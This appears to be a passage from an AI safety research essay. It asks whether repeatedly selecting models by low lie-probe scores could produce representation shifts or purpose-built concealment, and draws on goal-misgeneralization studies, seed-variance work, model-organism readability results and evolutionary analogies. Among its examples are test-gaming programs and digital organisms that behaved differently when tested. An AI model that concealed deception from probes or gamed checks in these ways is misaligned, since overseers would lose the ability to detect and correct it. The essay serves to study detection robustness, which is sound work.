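The most important comparison is with a series of rounds in which the researchers choose the winner at random, which would show how much ordinary training alone degrades the probes. Choosing at random from eight models is the same as training only one, so this series would take an eighth of the compute. A third series could train against the same probe, to confirm that the measurements detect obfuscation when the pressure is strong. A fourth could restart from the winner's recipe instead of its weights, to measure how much inheriting the weights matters.

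After every round, the researchers would use hidden tests to measure how often the winner cheats. They would then measure average scores and d′ on fresh questions for the probe that made the choice, for held-out probes fitted at the start, and for new probes fitted to the winner. Running the winner's text through the original model as well would separate changes in the text from changes in the internals. Different results would point to different outcomes:

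| Result after several rounds, compared with random choice | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Cheating scores low on the questions used for selection, but not on fresh ones | Lucky pass |
| Old probes separate cheating from honest work less well, but new ones do not | Representation shift that refitting repairs |
| New probes of several kinds get worse at reading many different concepts | Broad representation shift |
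| New probes read other concepts well, but fail when the model cheats | Possible purpose-built concealment |

The last result would not prove concealment on its own, because the model might have stopped representing its behaviour as cheating. Researchers would also need to find the mechanism that hides the cheating and show that disabling it makes the cheating detectable again.

A broad shift could be too small to notice in a single series. In the earlier example with invented variances, choosing the best of eight on one probe lowered readability by 0.14 standard deviations of the probe's score in each round. If half of that carried over, ten rounds would lower it by about 0.7. But even with random choice, readability would drift up or down by around 0.5 over ten rounds. With five series of each kind, the expected difference would be only 2.2 standard errors, and the experiment would take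 400 training runs with selection and 50 without. Selecting on the average of ten probes would raise the difference to about 3.3 standard errors with no extra training, because noise would affect each choice less.

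## Goal misgeneralization and the differences between training runs

Nobody has run that experiment, so the argument about what selection can produce rests partly on analogy. The closest analogy within machine learning is goal misgeneralization, in which a model gets correct feedback throughout training but still learns an unintended goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to get past enemies and obstacles and reach a coin, which was the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

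The feedback was correct throughout training, but moving right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on those levels could not distinguish the two goals. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, and the agent misgeneralized in the same way.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward R that the designers chose, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward R′ that the agent appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment earns little of R because it is competently pursuing a different R′. This requires training varied enough to produce real skill, and a proxy that correlates with R in training but not in the new environment. Both conditions are easy to meet. Which goal the agent learns then depends mostly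 on which is easier for that kind of model to learn. Proxies are often easier because they can rely on simpler features or provide reward more often.

When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin much more often, and moving it in more levels helped further. Varying the reward's position helped less in a maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner and the agent learned to head for the corner. It kept relying on location even when the cheese could be anywhere in an area around the corner, until that area was quite large. Heading for the corner probably still worked well enough in most of those mazes, so they did little to distinguish that goal from reaching the cheese.

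The researchers also found that two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave high values to positions near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The actor, which chooses the actions, simply headed right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. A developer who examined the critic would have correctly concluded that the agent did not value the coin, but wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

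*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a case that nobody had set up on purpose. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It kept following even though it could observe the penalties it was getting.

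These older results come from small game-playing agents, but researchers have since found similar behaviour in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent of CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice training question was option A. The models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data they had never trained on. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization in the same family as emergent misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even good training data can cause misalignment. This happened across four models and three tasks, however strictly the researchers defined a misaligned answer.

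*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a newer remedy than moving the coins. The method concentrates training on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent has learned a proxy, those situations tend to distinguish the proxy from the real goal, so the method can make much more use of a few rare counterexamples.

### What a low score leaves open

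In CoinRun, an agent can succeed on the training levels by learning either to fetch the coin or to move right, so the levels don't determine which goal it learns. A developer who selects a model for its low score on a lie probe faces the same ambiguity, because the model may be honest or the probe may be unable to detect its lies. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two settings of a model's weights that do equally well in training but differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance.

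They also considered whether interpretability tools might let developers select models that behave well for good reasons when outputs cannot distinguish a good goal from a bad one. They warned that this might produce a deceptive model whose deception the tools also miss. The tools, like the reward, would then fail to distinguish a good goal from a bad one.

The analogy supports the claim that an unintended property can pass through selection even if nobody aims for it and it scores no higher than the intended one. In CoinRun, the proxy and the real goal earned the same reward during training, and the agent learned the proxy because it was easier to learn. A representation shift could also be selected without scoring higher if it happened to be common among the candidates.

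In CoinRun, however, gradient descent built the habit of moving right over millions of steps, because moving right earned reward. The wrong goal was easier to learn than the right one, so training produced it reliably. A probe that a developer uses only to choose among finished models does not change those models. For selection to go wrong as reliably, ordinary training, without any influence from the probe, would have to produce misaligned models that are hard to read more often than honest ones.

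Simplicity also counts against purpose-built concealment. The wrong goal in CoinRun was simpler than the intended one, since an agent that moves right doesn't need to recognize coins. Storing "deception" in an unusual direction doesn't require extra machinery either, whereas concealment requires machinery that doesn't increase the reward if the detector's score isn't part of it. Goal misgeneralization is therefore decent evidence that representation shifts could go undetected, but poor evidence that models would develop purpose-built concealment.

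Shah and colleagues discuss a hypothetical deceptive model, which has a bad goal and behaves well because it knows that developers would otherwise shut it down. Such a model would behave like a good one throughout training. But it would fool people through general knowledge and planning, not through internal mechanisms for defeating a probe. The researchers expect interpretability to be especially useful against it because its internals would have to represent that its developers did not want what it was planning. They also say that their examples reveal little about how common goal misgeneralization is, because they designed many of the examples to show it.

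The readability check, in which a developer tells a model to lie about simple facts, serves the same purpose as moving the coin because it separates the two explanations for a low score. Suppose two candidates both score 0.05 on ordinary questions, but when told to lie, one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1. The second candidate's low score on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of honesty. The maze result is a reason to vary these lies, since cases that differ only slightly from the usual questions may not separate the two explanations.

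### Equal scores, different models

All of this matters only if the candidates differ in ways that the developer's choice can act on.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to test how much training runs differ. Each model was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and the same starting weights for BERT, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

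The researchers then tested the models on questions that a model gets wrong if it takes the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66%. Some models had largely learned to use word order and others had hardly done so, though their scores on the standard test were similar.

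D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data. They retrained image classifiers with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and tested them on distorted pictures. The table compares the spread in their results with the spread in McCoy and colleagues' results.

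| Models | Standard test: average (standard deviation) | Harder test: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 BERT models | 84% (under 0.5 points) | Shortcut fails: 28% (12 points) |
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 75.9% (0.1 points) | Pixelated images: 19.7% (2.4 points) |
| 30 BiT image classifiers | 86.2% (0.1 points) | Altered contrast: 46.2% (1.9 points) |

Choosing among eight models can matter a good deal, but only if the developer tests for the right thing. If the BERT models' scores on the harder questions are roughly normally distributed, the best of eight would average about 45% on those questions instead of 28%. Choosing by the standard test would gain a fraction of a point on that test and perhaps nothing on the harder questions. D'Amour and colleagues found that the image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures correlated only weakly with their accuracy on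 distorted ones.

Performance was also only weakly correlated across the different kinds of distortion. A classifier that did well on pixelated images was not noticeably better than others on blurred ones. If readability behaves the same way, models from different seeds would each be hard for particular probes to read, but few would be hard for probes in general. Choosing among seeds would then be a difficult way to reduce readability across many detectors. However, estimates from 50 models are too imprecise to rule out a moderate common factor, and image distortions are very different from lie probes.

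Some weaknesses appeared in every model. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", no BERT model got more than 4% of the shortcut questions right. A developer could have trained hundreds of candidates this way without finding one that handled passive sentences. Similarly, a developer could not select a model that conceals its internals if training never produced one.

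Runs that begin from the same starting point can also end in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found this in the BERT models, where those that relied on the shortcut lay in a different basin from those that did not. Small random differences in fine-tuning were therefore enough to put models on opposite sides of a region of higher loss. A similar region might separate ordinary models from models that fool probes.

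Models differ in how much of the variation between runs is real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller one, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21 points. The squares of those figures imply that about 7% of the variance was real and the rest came from the choice of test questions. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another, so picking the best run of the smaller model would mostly select for luck. Fine-tuning was much less stable for the larger model, and about 86% of its variance was real.

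There is less evidence about modern language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) calls the influence of seeds on them underexplored, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. That study used three seeds per model, which gives only a rough idea of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Many papers also report only the average over seeds, which removes the differences that a developer would be choosing among.

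### How far readability depends on the recipe

The studies so far measured models' behavior. A developer who selects with a probe also needs to know how much candidates differ in how easily tools can read them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), which first appeared in July 2026, measured this directly in model organisms. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault so that they can test detection tools. The first version of the study covered 54 models. The current one covers 61, plus 96 more that learned from the outputs of other models.

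Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers started from two small open models with about a billion weights each and instilled the quirks in seven ways. Six of these added a separate round of training at the end, using pairs of better and worse answers, example conversations, or invented documents that mentioned the quirk indirectly. Each kind of data was used either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated material. The seventh worked the quirk into the original preference training of an open model called OLMo. According to the July summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the quirk made up less than 2.5% of the data at that stage.

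A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers tuned each training method to produce a given quirk about equally often. The submarine models, for example, mentioned submarines in roughly 75 to 80% of answers on military subjects. Differences in readability therefore had to come mostly from how the model acquired the quirk.

The researchers then tried to find the quirks with four tools, using prompts unrelated to the quirks. Activation oracles answered questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. For activation steering, the researchers calculated the average difference between the quirky model's activations and a clean model's, then added a multiple of it to the quirky model's activations as it wrote, to exaggerate whatever training had changed. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translated activations into the words they pointed towards. For the oracles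 and steering, the researchers had another language model guess the quirk from the results without telling it what to look for.

The accuracy of the guesses depended heavily on the training method. With activation oracles, the guesses were right 41.1% of the time on average for models that had been through one of the seven kinds of training, and 10.8% for models with the integrated training alone. The average was 16.3% for "students", which had learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a quirky model built on the other base. Among students, the guesses were least accurate for those of the integrated models (4.8%), followed by those of models that had learned from answer pairs in a separate round (6.0%).

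Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for every quirk with both oracles and steering. Otherwise the ranking of methods was hard to predict and changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data made quirks clearly harder for oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and clearly easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Models trained on submarine examples generated from scratch were harder to read than models trained on examples adapted from existing material, even though the quirk and the training method were the same.

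The random order of the training data made very little difference to the scores. The researchers retrained all seven OLMo versions of the cake model with two other orderings, and each version's scores changed little compared with the gaps between methods. Seven sets of three runs are stronger evidence than one set. But the tools rarely found the cake quirk, which left little room for the scores to vary. Scores for a quirk that is easier to find might vary more. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights.

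No detector influenced the training of these models, and there was no incentive for concealment. Readability still fell by a factor of at least 2.5 when the researchers changed only how they instilled the quirk. Large differences in readability can therefore exist among candidates before selection begins, as the argument for representation shifts requires, but the study provides no evidence of purpose-built concealment.

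The comparison might partly reflect traces of training rather than how models encode quirks. The researchers suggest that models with a separate final round are easy to read because their training data had an unnatural style, and students never see that data. If so, the hard-to-read models are the normal ones, and a probe that does well on model organisms may do worse on misalignment that arises in ordinary training. The models were also small and the quirks harmless. A probe built to detect lying might also be more stable than tools that search for an unknown quirk.

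### Why recipes matter more than seeds

Suppose all of a developer's candidates have the same quirk, half of them directly trained and half students. The developer discards any candidate in which one guess with an activation oracle finds the quirk. At the average rates above, students are 1.4 times as likely to survive, so their share rises from 50% to 59%. If each new round uses the two methods in the proportions that survived the previous one, students make up about 85% of the survivors after five rounds. The developer would be moving towards a method that makes quirks harder to find, without making the quirk less common.

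Seeds are much less likely to cause this kind of drift. In the cake models, changing the data order barely affected readability, so there was little for selection to act on. A good seed is also hard to pass on without keeping the run's weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites research in which training runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because of tiny differences in how the hardware did the calculations. When researchers write down what worked and apply it to the next, larger model, they carry over the recipe rather than the seed.

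Training recipes are also what a developer would most want to compare. Better data and methods are the most likely way to get a more honest model, and choosing only among seeds gives up most of that benefit. But a new recipe can change both the model's honesty and how readable its internals are at the same time.

The strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* came from comparing a quirky model with a clean one. A developer running several rounds can always compare the latest model with the previous winner. This should help to reveal a fault that the latest round introduced, but it would not reveal one that the previous winner already had.

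A developer could also measure readability separately for each recipe by training an extra model with that recipe, planting a harmless quirk in its data, and recording how often the tool finds the quirk. Suppose the tool finds the quirk 80% of the time under one recipe and 20% under another, and finds real misalignment at the same rates. If 10% of each recipe's candidates are aligned and aligned candidates always pass, a candidate that passes has a 36% chance of being aligned if it came from the first recipe and a 12% chance if it came from the second, even if the two candidates have identical scores.

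## What evolution shows about coarse selection

The studies of recipes and seeds cover a single round of selection. The best-documented examples of selection over many rounds come from evolution. When farmers weed a field, they decide which plants reproduce, much as a developer uses a probe to decide which candidate model to build on. Neither the weeding nor the probe's score alters the surviving plants or models themselves.

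One thought experiment applies this to internals. A robot measures activity in the brain region responsible for anger and, whenever the human population passes a million, removes the half with the highest readings. The first removal would make people less angry on average, because the readings had been a fair measure of anger. After many generations, people might be as angry as ever, but with the anger arising in a region the robot does not measure, which would be a representation shift. Four real cases give a better idea of how much selection such changes take and whether selection can also produce purpose-built concealment.

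### Foxes bred for tameness

A Russian experiment on silver foxes is the case closest in scale to a developer with eight candidates. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred the foxes that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021), about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation became parents. Within eight to ten generations, the foxes whined and wagged their tails when people approached.

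If tameness is normally distributed, parents chosen this way are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than their generation. The comparable figure for the best of eight models is 1.42. Ten rounds of selection at roughly this strength can therefore change a trait a great deal if the trait varies and offspring inherit it. Both conditions held for the foxes. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* argues that such a fast response points to genetic variation already present in the founders.

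The foxes also seem to have become tame, not just good at passing the test. They had lower levels of stress hormones than unselected foxes, though the breeders had not used hormone levels to choose parents. For a developer, this is like a held-out detector giving the same result as the one used for selection.

*The domestication of the larynx* describes a breeding experiment, famous mainly for its side effects, in which animals bred only for tameness developed white spots, floppy ears and curly tails within six generations. If selecting for one trait reliably changes others, selecting models by a probe score might unintentionally change how they encode information in general.

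But some of these traits were older than the experiment. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the late 1800s. The breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. Some of their foxes had floppy ears, and photographs from the 1920s show foxes that were already friendly.

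The Russian team also kept an unselected group, which gives a rough idea of what selection added. White spotting occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age were almost equally rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. If these traits were directly linked to tameness, the tamer foxes in the selected group should have been more likely to have them, but Lord and colleagues found no evidence that they were. They also argue that both groups were small enough for chance to explain even large genetic differences between them. Kistner and colleagues note, however, that the breeders periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit the effect of chance.

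Kistner and colleagues compared 73 fox skulls. The selected and unselected foxes differed little from each other, while wild foxes differed from both about three times as much. Most of the change in skull shape therefore came from something other than selection for tameness, such as the earlier decades of farming.

Other biologists have defended the claim that the side effects are real. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, calls their criteria too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* recounts a further objection by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. She argues that the founders were already partly domesticated, so finding the traits in them cannot refute the idea that domestication produces those traits. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication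 Syndrome* that the evidence was still insufficient.

The dispute shows why a developer needs a baseline, since a model that is hard to read after ten rounds may descend from a first model that was also hard to read. Chance is also a bigger problem than it was for the foxes, because a developer who keeps one winner per round passes every accident of that model's training to all eight of its successors. So the foxes are good evidence that modest selection can improve the trait it targets, but only weak evidence that it causes anything like a representation shift.

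### Bacteria that expel many drugs

Bacteria have efflux pumps, proteins that push toxic substances out of the cell. One pump in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, AcrAB-TolC, can expel many unrelated drugs. The gene *acrR* normally keeps the number of these pumps low, so a mutation that damages this one gene can make a cell resistant to several drugs at once. Such a mutation is the closest biological parallel to a single change that defeats many probes.

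Li and Mitchell (2026), in *Nonantibiotic-driven evolution reveals rare but predictable routes to broad antibiotic resistance*, measured how often such a change takes over a population. They exposed *E. coli* to 19 antibiotics and 21 medicines for other purposes, with four separate populations for each drug. Every day for 23 days, they moved 1/200 of each culture into fresh liquid, and they raised the dose every fourth day. Growing back 200-fold takes between seven and eight doublings, so the experiment lasted about 175 generations. A dense millilitre of *E. coli* typically holds around a billion cells, so each transfer would have carried over several million. A dividing cell copies its whole genome, so inheritance was nearly complete.

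Li and Mitchell isolated 160 strains at the end of the experiment, and 154 of them had become resistant to the drug they had grown in. The researchers then tested the strains against 21 antibiotics from eight classes. Only eight of the 40 drugs had produced resistance to three or more classes. Most of the others had produced resistance to a single drug or class, or to no antibiotic. Broad resistance usually came from mutations in genes that control the same pump. Of the 32 strains from those eight drugs, 19 had a mutation in *acrR*, and others had mutations in different genes that control the pump.

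Most selection therefore favoured a narrow change, even though a single mutation could produce a broad one. The drugs that led to broad resistance were also fairly consistent across the four populations. If detectors behave like these drugs, the choice of detector may matter more than luck in whether a developer gets a broad shift. But Li and Mitchell point out that earlier experiments found broad resistance with more antibiotics, probably because they ran for longer or applied stronger selection. More rounds of selection could therefore make a broad change more likely.

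Resistance to one drug can also make bacteria more vulnerable to another, which is called collateral sensitivity. Maeda, Iwasawa and colleagues (2020), in *High-throughput laboratory evolution reveals evolutionary constraints in Escherichia coli*, grew bacteria under 95 harmful chemicals for 250 to 280 generations and studied the strains from 47 of them in detail. Adapting to one chemical gave resistance to the other in 336 of 2,162 possible pairings (16%) and increased sensitivity to it in 157 (7%). Lázár, Nagy and colleagues (2014), in *Genome-wide analysis captures the determinants of the antibiotic cross-resistance interaction network*, likewise found that resistance mutations often made bacteria more sensitive to many other drugs.

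The coding experiment with six detectors had similarly mixed results. *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics* reports that even the same pair of drugs can show either cross-resistance or collateral sensitivity, depending on how the bacteria became resistant. Likewise, testing a pair of detectors once might not reveal how they will behave together after a different kind of change.

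The bacteria support the possibility of a broad representation shift, with two qualifications. First, the pump existed before the experiment, so selection only had to favour cells that made more of it. It is unknown whether language models already have a similarly simple setting that makes their internals harder to read in general. Second, the bacterial populations were enormous. A change that occurs in one cell in a million would be expected about five times among five million cells, but the chance of finding such a change among eight candidates is 0.0008%.

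### Weeds that look like rice

Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but one form in Asian rice fields grows upright and has green stems, so farmers easily mistake it for rice. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, explains how this probably happened. Farmers weeded their paddies by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Over "hundreds of generations", the plants they missed were the ones that left seeds.

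A team from Zhejiang University and other institutions looked for traces of this selection in the weed's DNA. They studied 328 samples, some from mimics and some from ordinary plants, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019). The researchers had grown the samples in a paddy to see which ones resembled rice. The team found that the mimics descended from ordinary barnyard grass and appeared about 1,000 years ago, when China's population was growing fast and farmers may have weeded more intensively. They also found signs of selection in stretches of DNA containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, which controls the angle at which side shoots grow.

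Nobody counted the weeds, but the population must have been very large. At one plant per square metre, 100 hectares of paddy would hold a million weeds. The weeders checked nearly all of them every season, and each surviving plant passed its genes to its seeds.

Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the mimic has never become widespread in the country's main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, suspects this is because American farmers rely on machines and do not weed by eye. If he is right, the United States is roughly a control group, and the resemblance spreads only where a detector selects for it.

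This makes the weeds much better evidence of purpose-built concealment than the foxes or the bacteria. Their resemblance to rice serves to hide them from farmers while they still compete with the crop. Selection produced it without gradients and without the plants representing anything about farmers. However, the mechanism is simple: it adjusts the angle and colour of parts that barnyard grass already had, and the plant looks the same whether or not a farmer is nearby. The disguise also works only against detection by appearance, since a DNA test could identify the mimics at once. A model with the equivalent change would have a fixed disguise, not machinery that switches on when it is about to deceive.

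It is also unclear how long such a disguise lasts once selection stops. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a researcher on the study asks whether mimicry has disadvantages for barnyard grass and whether the grass is losing it now that farmers use herbicides. If concealment has disadvantages, changing detectors might be enough to make it fade.

### Digital organisms that stopped for the test

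Concealment that does depend on the test has evolved in software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes Charles Ofria's experiment with small computer programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study how programs become robust to harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop them from evolving faster replication.

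He therefore added a filter. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, placed the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise.

The test environment always used the same inputs. Programs evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly everywhere else. Ofria's filter only kept or deleted finished mutants, just as a developer keeps or discards finished models. It still produced behaviour whose function was to get past the filter, which makes this the clearest of the four cases of purpose-built concealment. However, the filter measured behaviour, not internals.

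Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because programs evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow and passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. This falls between a lucky pass and concealment, because each pass was a matter of chance, but the programs inherited the randomness that made such passes likely. Repeating the test would have helped. If the results of ten tests were independent, only about one such program in 1,000 would have passed them all.

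Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, instead of relying on a separate test, and deleting any program that replicated faster than its ancestors. The equivalent for a developer would be to monitor models in real use and compare each with its predecessors.

The anecdote gives no population size or number of generations, so it shows that filtering can produce concealment but not how much filtering that takes. Two features of the experiment made concealment easier. First, the forbidden trait was valuable outside the test, so programs that hid it had a constant advantage. A developer would create the same situation by rewarding a model for passing coding tests that it can cheat on, then discarding candidates that a probe catches cheating. Second, the programs needed only a fixed input to respond to and a way to stop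 copying themselves, and both were readily available.

Other anecdotes in the collection suggest that simple exploits usually come first. An evolutionary program-repair system was asked to fix a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, so it and all its competitors received perfect scores. Researchers fixed these problems by changing the tests. Neither exploit required elaborate machinery, and language model developers should probably also expect flaws in their tests to matter before concealment inside the model does.

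### How much selection can add in a generation

Biologists have tried to calculate, in bits, how much selection can achieve per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple version. Suppose two parents have 16 offspring. In a stable population, an average of two will go on to breed. Selection has then kept one in eight, which is 3 bits, the same as when a developer chooses one model out of eight. That is a maximum, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

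The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached a lower figure in 1961 by working out what selection costs. Suppose a share p of the population has a certain gene variant, and selection spreads it to everyone. Chance alone would eventually do this with probability p, so the result is worth log₂(1/p) bits. But the variant can take over only if individuals without it leave fewer descendants, and the total fitness lost along the way is about ln(1/p). Dividing one by the other gives

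bits gained per generation = L / ln 2

where L is the fitness lost per generation. Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used a value of 0.199 for L, which corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. At that standard rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals would have accumulated around 100 million bits in the past 500 million years.

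The physicist David MacKay later argued that sex makes selection far more powerful. He estimated that a population gains up to roughly one bit per generation from mutation alone. With recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes in their offspring, it can gain on the order of √G bits for a genome of size G. His model assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently, so the number of good genes varies among offspring by an amount proportional to √G, like the number of heads in G coin tosses. Keeping the fitter half of the offspring raises the average by a similar amount. For a genome of 100 million units, this gives around 10,000 bits per generation instead of one.

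MacKay had disputed a critic's much lower limit. The critic replied that no real organism's fitness is strictly additive, so MacKay's estimate does not apply to them. Genes often work only in combination, and shuffling them can break up good combinations as well as create them. More recent work looks for limits that depend less on the assumption of additive fitness. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* uses KL divergence, which also applies to best-of-N selection, and shows that population size and variation in fitness limit how fast a population can gain information.

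A developer who builds each round on a single winner resembles an asexual species, because any useful change in a losing candidate is lost. Combining parts of several good recipes would be more like recombination, and could bring together improvements from different candidates, but also changes that make internals hard to read. The critic's objection would still matter, since data that works well with one training method may not work with another.

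### A handful of models against millions of plants

The developer's selection is surprisingly strong when measured in bits. Choosing one model in eight for ten rounds supplies at most 30 bits, about as much as 100 generations at Kimura's rate. Noise and incomplete inheritance would reduce that considerably, but too few bits per round is not the main reason to expect less from a developer than from hand weeding.

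A bigger difference is the supply of variation. If a million weeds grow each season for 500 seasons, weeders test 500 million plants. A developer who trains eight models in each of ten rounds tests 80. A rare variant has to exist before selection can favour it. Among a million plants, a one-in-a-million variant has about a 63% chance of appearing in any one season and is almost certain to appear within five. The developer would almost certainly never see a variant that rare. Starting from one plant in a million, the variant would take about 70 generations to spread to the whole population at Kimura's rate.

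| Case | Population | Generations | What descendants inherited | Outcome it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 130 founders | About 10 | Genes of the chosen parents | Real improvement, with weak evidence of representation shift |
| Bacteria | Millions of cells per culture | About 175 | Nearly the whole genome | Broad representation shift |
| Barnyard grass | Probably millions | Hundreds | Genes, through seeds | Simple purpose-built concealment |
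| Digital organisms | Not reported | Not reported | Program code | Purpose-built concealment, then inherited luck |
| Models chosen with a probe | 8 | 10 | Weights or recipe | Unknown |

The developer's selection process is much closer to the fox breeders' than to the rice farmers' in population size and number of rounds. This suggests that selection would mostly act on differences already common among the candidates and would rarely assemble something new.

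### Why models might need fewer rounds

The comparison could still make models look safer than they are. Most mutations do nothing or cause harm, whereas each candidate model comes from a training run in which gradient descent has made many thousands of useful adjustments. Eight training runs can therefore differ much more in sophisticated behaviour than eight mutant plants can, even though the probe has guided none of the runs.

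Models may also start with the ability to deceive. Barnyard grass had to evolve its disguise, but a language model has learned from human writing how people lie and how investigators catch them. Selection might then only need to make that ability more active, as it did with the efflux pump. Knowing how to write a convincing lie is useful against a monitor that reads text, but it does not obviously give a model control over its own activations, so it is less certain that selection could defeat a probe this way.

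Another difference from evolution is that mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, while a researcher who wants a lower probe score makes changes that seem likely to lower it. This could save many rounds of blind search, and some of the changes might unintentionally make lies harder to read from the model's internals.

But foresight also helps with prevention. Researchers can keep earlier models for comparison, question an improvement that seems too good, and replace a compromised test, as Ofria did. Rice farmers had no record of what their weeds used to look like and probably didn't know that weeding was changing them.

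### Whether evolution is a guide to machine learning

Some researchers doubt that much can be learned about AI from evolution. In 2023, AI researcher Quintin Pope argued against using human evolution to predict how AI systems will develop. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up a brain that does most of its learning within a lifetime. Nearly all of that learning is lost at death, apart from what people pass on through culture. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the network itself and keeps the results. On this view, humanity's sudden gain in abilities came largely from culture removing a bottleneck that AI training never had.

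Pope's objection is about training, and how well it applies to selection depends on what the developer keeps between rounds. If each round trains a new model from scratch with the winner's recipe, the recipe corresponds to the genome and the training run to a lifetime, with the weights discarded at the end. Evolution is then a fairly good structural match. If the developer continues from the winner's weights, everything the model has learned carries over, and models could change faster than the biological cases suggest.

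Douglas's essay *Optimisation* (May 2026) makes a different distinction, between selective and predictive optimisation. Drug-resistant bacteria do well because the others died, whereas a hacker who breaks into a secure system does well by predicting what will work. Douglas argues that people tend to mistake selective optimisation for predictive optimisation, and so see intention where there is only selection. They may also underestimate how much searching went into a result, because the search is not visible in the result itself.

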